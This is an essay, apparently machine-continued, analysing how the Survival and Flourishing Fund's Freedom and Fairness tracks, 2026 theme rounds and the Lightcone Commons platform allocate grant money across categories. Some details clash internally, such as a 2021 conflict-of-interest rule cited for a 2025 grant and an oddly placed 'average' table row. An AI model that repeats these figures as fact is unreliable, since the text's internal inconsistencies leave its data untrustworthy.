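The Survival and Flourishing Fund added its Freedom and Fairness tracks in 2024. *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026) calls a society free when people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and fair when morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's chances in life. For each of these smaller tracks, the fund chose evaluators committed to that track's value. It hoped the tracks would encourage strong supporters of each value to apply.

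In 2025 there were six evaluators in the Main Track and three in each of the others. The money they directed was very different from the plan:

| Evaluators | Planned | Recommended | Planned share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | 60% | 44% |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | 20% | 41% |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | 20% | 5% |
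| Average of all evaluators | – | $3.58 million | – | 10% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round exceeded its estimate, as earlier rounds often had. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that seven of the fund's ten general rounds from 2019 to 2024 ended above the top of the estimate, although one did so by only about $10,000. The division of the extra money in 2025 was more surprising. If that money had followed the planned shares, Freedom evaluators would have directed about $6.9 million, half of what they actually directed.

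Applicants could mark their proposals as aimed at freedom, fairness or both, and the fund also reported the totals that way:

| What the application was aimed at | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Neither | $18.91 million |
| Both freedom and fairness | $10.71 million |
| Fairness only | $3.60 million |
| Freedom only | $1.11 million |

Applications aimed at freedom, alone or together with fairness, received $11.82 million from all the evaluators combined. Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of that went to applications that didn't mention freedom as an aim. The mismatch is larger for fairness. Applications aimed at fairness received $14.31 million, at least $12.5 million of which came from outside the Fairness Track. The fund said that evaluators crossed track boundaries substantially, which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

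The track that paid for a grant also doesn't reliably show who valued it. Suppose a Main and a Freedom evaluator both think a group should get $200,000, but the Main evaluator has other applicants to fund first. If the Freedom evaluator supplies the whole sum before then, the published table will show $0 from the Main Track. Conflicts of interest also affect which track pays. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the danger of AI systems that escape human control, got 97% of its $1.6 million from Freedom evaluators. Its president, Nate Soares, was one of the Main evaluators, and he couldn't fund it because the 2021 round's rules barred evaluators from funding groups in which they had a conflict of interest.

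The planned budgets didn't constrain the final allocations. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator, so a track could receive more money because he valued its evaluators' judgment. Two of the Freedom Track's only three evaluators, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had also served on it in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The track's large total could therefore reflect trust in one or two people more than a new interest in freedom.

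The tracks may still have been useful. The fund might never have recruited those evaluators for a single general panel, and some applicants might not have applied. About 45% of the money went to applications aimed at freedom, fairness or both, but marking an application that way was easy, so this doesn't show how many of them the tracks attracted. Nobody can tell whether the grants were better than the ones fixed budgets would have produced. The algorithm also favoured applicants who accepted part of their grant as a pledge to match other people's donations, so the results differ somewhat from a plain ranking by marginal value.

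Unlike a fixed budget, marginal value curves continue past the point where the money runs out, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund could tell other donors what it would have supported next. It did so in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

### The 2026 rounds

For 2026 the fund kept the three tracks, estimated at $14–28 million combined, and added three "theme rounds" of $2–4 million each. The themes are climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, which includes research on raising human intelligence. The theme rounds make up 30% of the planned funding.

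The theme rounds are much closer to category budgets than the tracks are. Each round has its own specialists, who read only the applications submitted to that theme, and an application can enter only one round. A project to replace meat with plant-based food could reduce both greenhouse emissions and animal suffering, but its backers would have to choose between the climate panel and the animal panel. If each panel counted only the benefits to its own theme, the project could lose in either round despite a high total value, like weight security in the $90 million example.

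The fund says it wants to support work that earlier rounds may not have funded. Whether separate budgets are the right solution depends on why that work went unfunded. If earlier evaluators didn't know enough about animal welfare, the fund could add specialists to the main round and let their proposals compete. If the evaluators knew enough but gave little weight to animals, the disagreement is about values, and a separate budget is easier to defend.

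The fund scheduled its main recommendations for September 2026 and those from the theme rounds for the end of November. Mowshowitz reports that the main round had more money and much better opportunities than before, and he would gladly have seen the same choices receive far more than was available. In the 2021 round, by contrast, any one evaluator with sole control of the money would have returned a substantial part of it. Protecting a category's budget does little harm when good projects are scarce, but when every track has strong projects waiting, money reserved for a weaker track leaves better projects elsewhere unfunded.

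### Keeping the specialists and moving the money

Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026, uses the S-Process for many funders at once. Each funder can rank projects, evaluators or both, and nobody can veto another funder's grants (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder has $2 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

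Evaluators on the platform can specialise without a reserved budget. They don't have to read every application, and Mowshowitz plans to skip any outside a few core interests. Money can still move between subjects, because funders can change how much they give through each evaluator. The Long Term Future Fund is sending most of its remaining money through the platform. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says the first round's grants are now decided.

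This freedom has a drawback. If no evaluator is interested in coups, a good proposal for coup safeguards may go unfunded because nobody estimated its value. A category with its own staff guarantees that somebody reads the proposal. A funder could get the same protection by reserving staff time for each category while letting grant money move between categories.

Themes can also give applicants a way into a broader funding round. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites applications to a themed fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and every application also enters the platform's general round. A project that fits the theme poorly can therefore still be considered for funding there.

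| Design | Who considers a proposal | How money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed category budgets | The category's own staff | Only when the funder sets new budgets |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Evaluators in all three tracks | Tallinn changes how much he defers to each evaluator |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, theme rounds | Specialists in one theme | Tallinn changes the size of a round |
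| Lightcone Commons | Any evaluator who is interested | Funders change their rankings of evaluators and projects |
| Epistemics Fund | The themed fund and the general round | Either source can pay for the project |

A single organisation could also guarantee each category a modest sum and let the categories compete for the rest. In the version of the $90 million example with diminishing returns, three equal budgets bought 380 risk units, and the best allocation bought 460. Suppose the funder guarantees $15 million each to misalignment, misuse and power concentration, with weight security under misalignment, and puts the other $45 million into a shared pool. Each manager estimates the total effect of the category's next $1 million, and the funder gives each $1 million from the pool to the category with the highest estimate. The whole pool goes to misalignment, and the funder buys 452.5 units,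 only 7.5 fewer than under the best allocation. The guarantees also let all three managers hire staff and make some promises to grantees.

This arrangement also limits the comparisons the head of the organisation has to make. The managers rank the proposals within their categories, and the head compares only the next proposal from each category.

The weak point is that managers get more money by exaggerating. Lightcone Commons has a similar problem, because evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without others noticing. In the example, moderate exaggeration does little damage. If the power-concentration manager doubled every estimate, that category would get $19 million instead of $15 million, and the total would fall from 452.5 units to about 445. The funder could make exaggeration harder by asking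 each manager to score a few proposals from other categories that narrowly won or missed funding from the pool.
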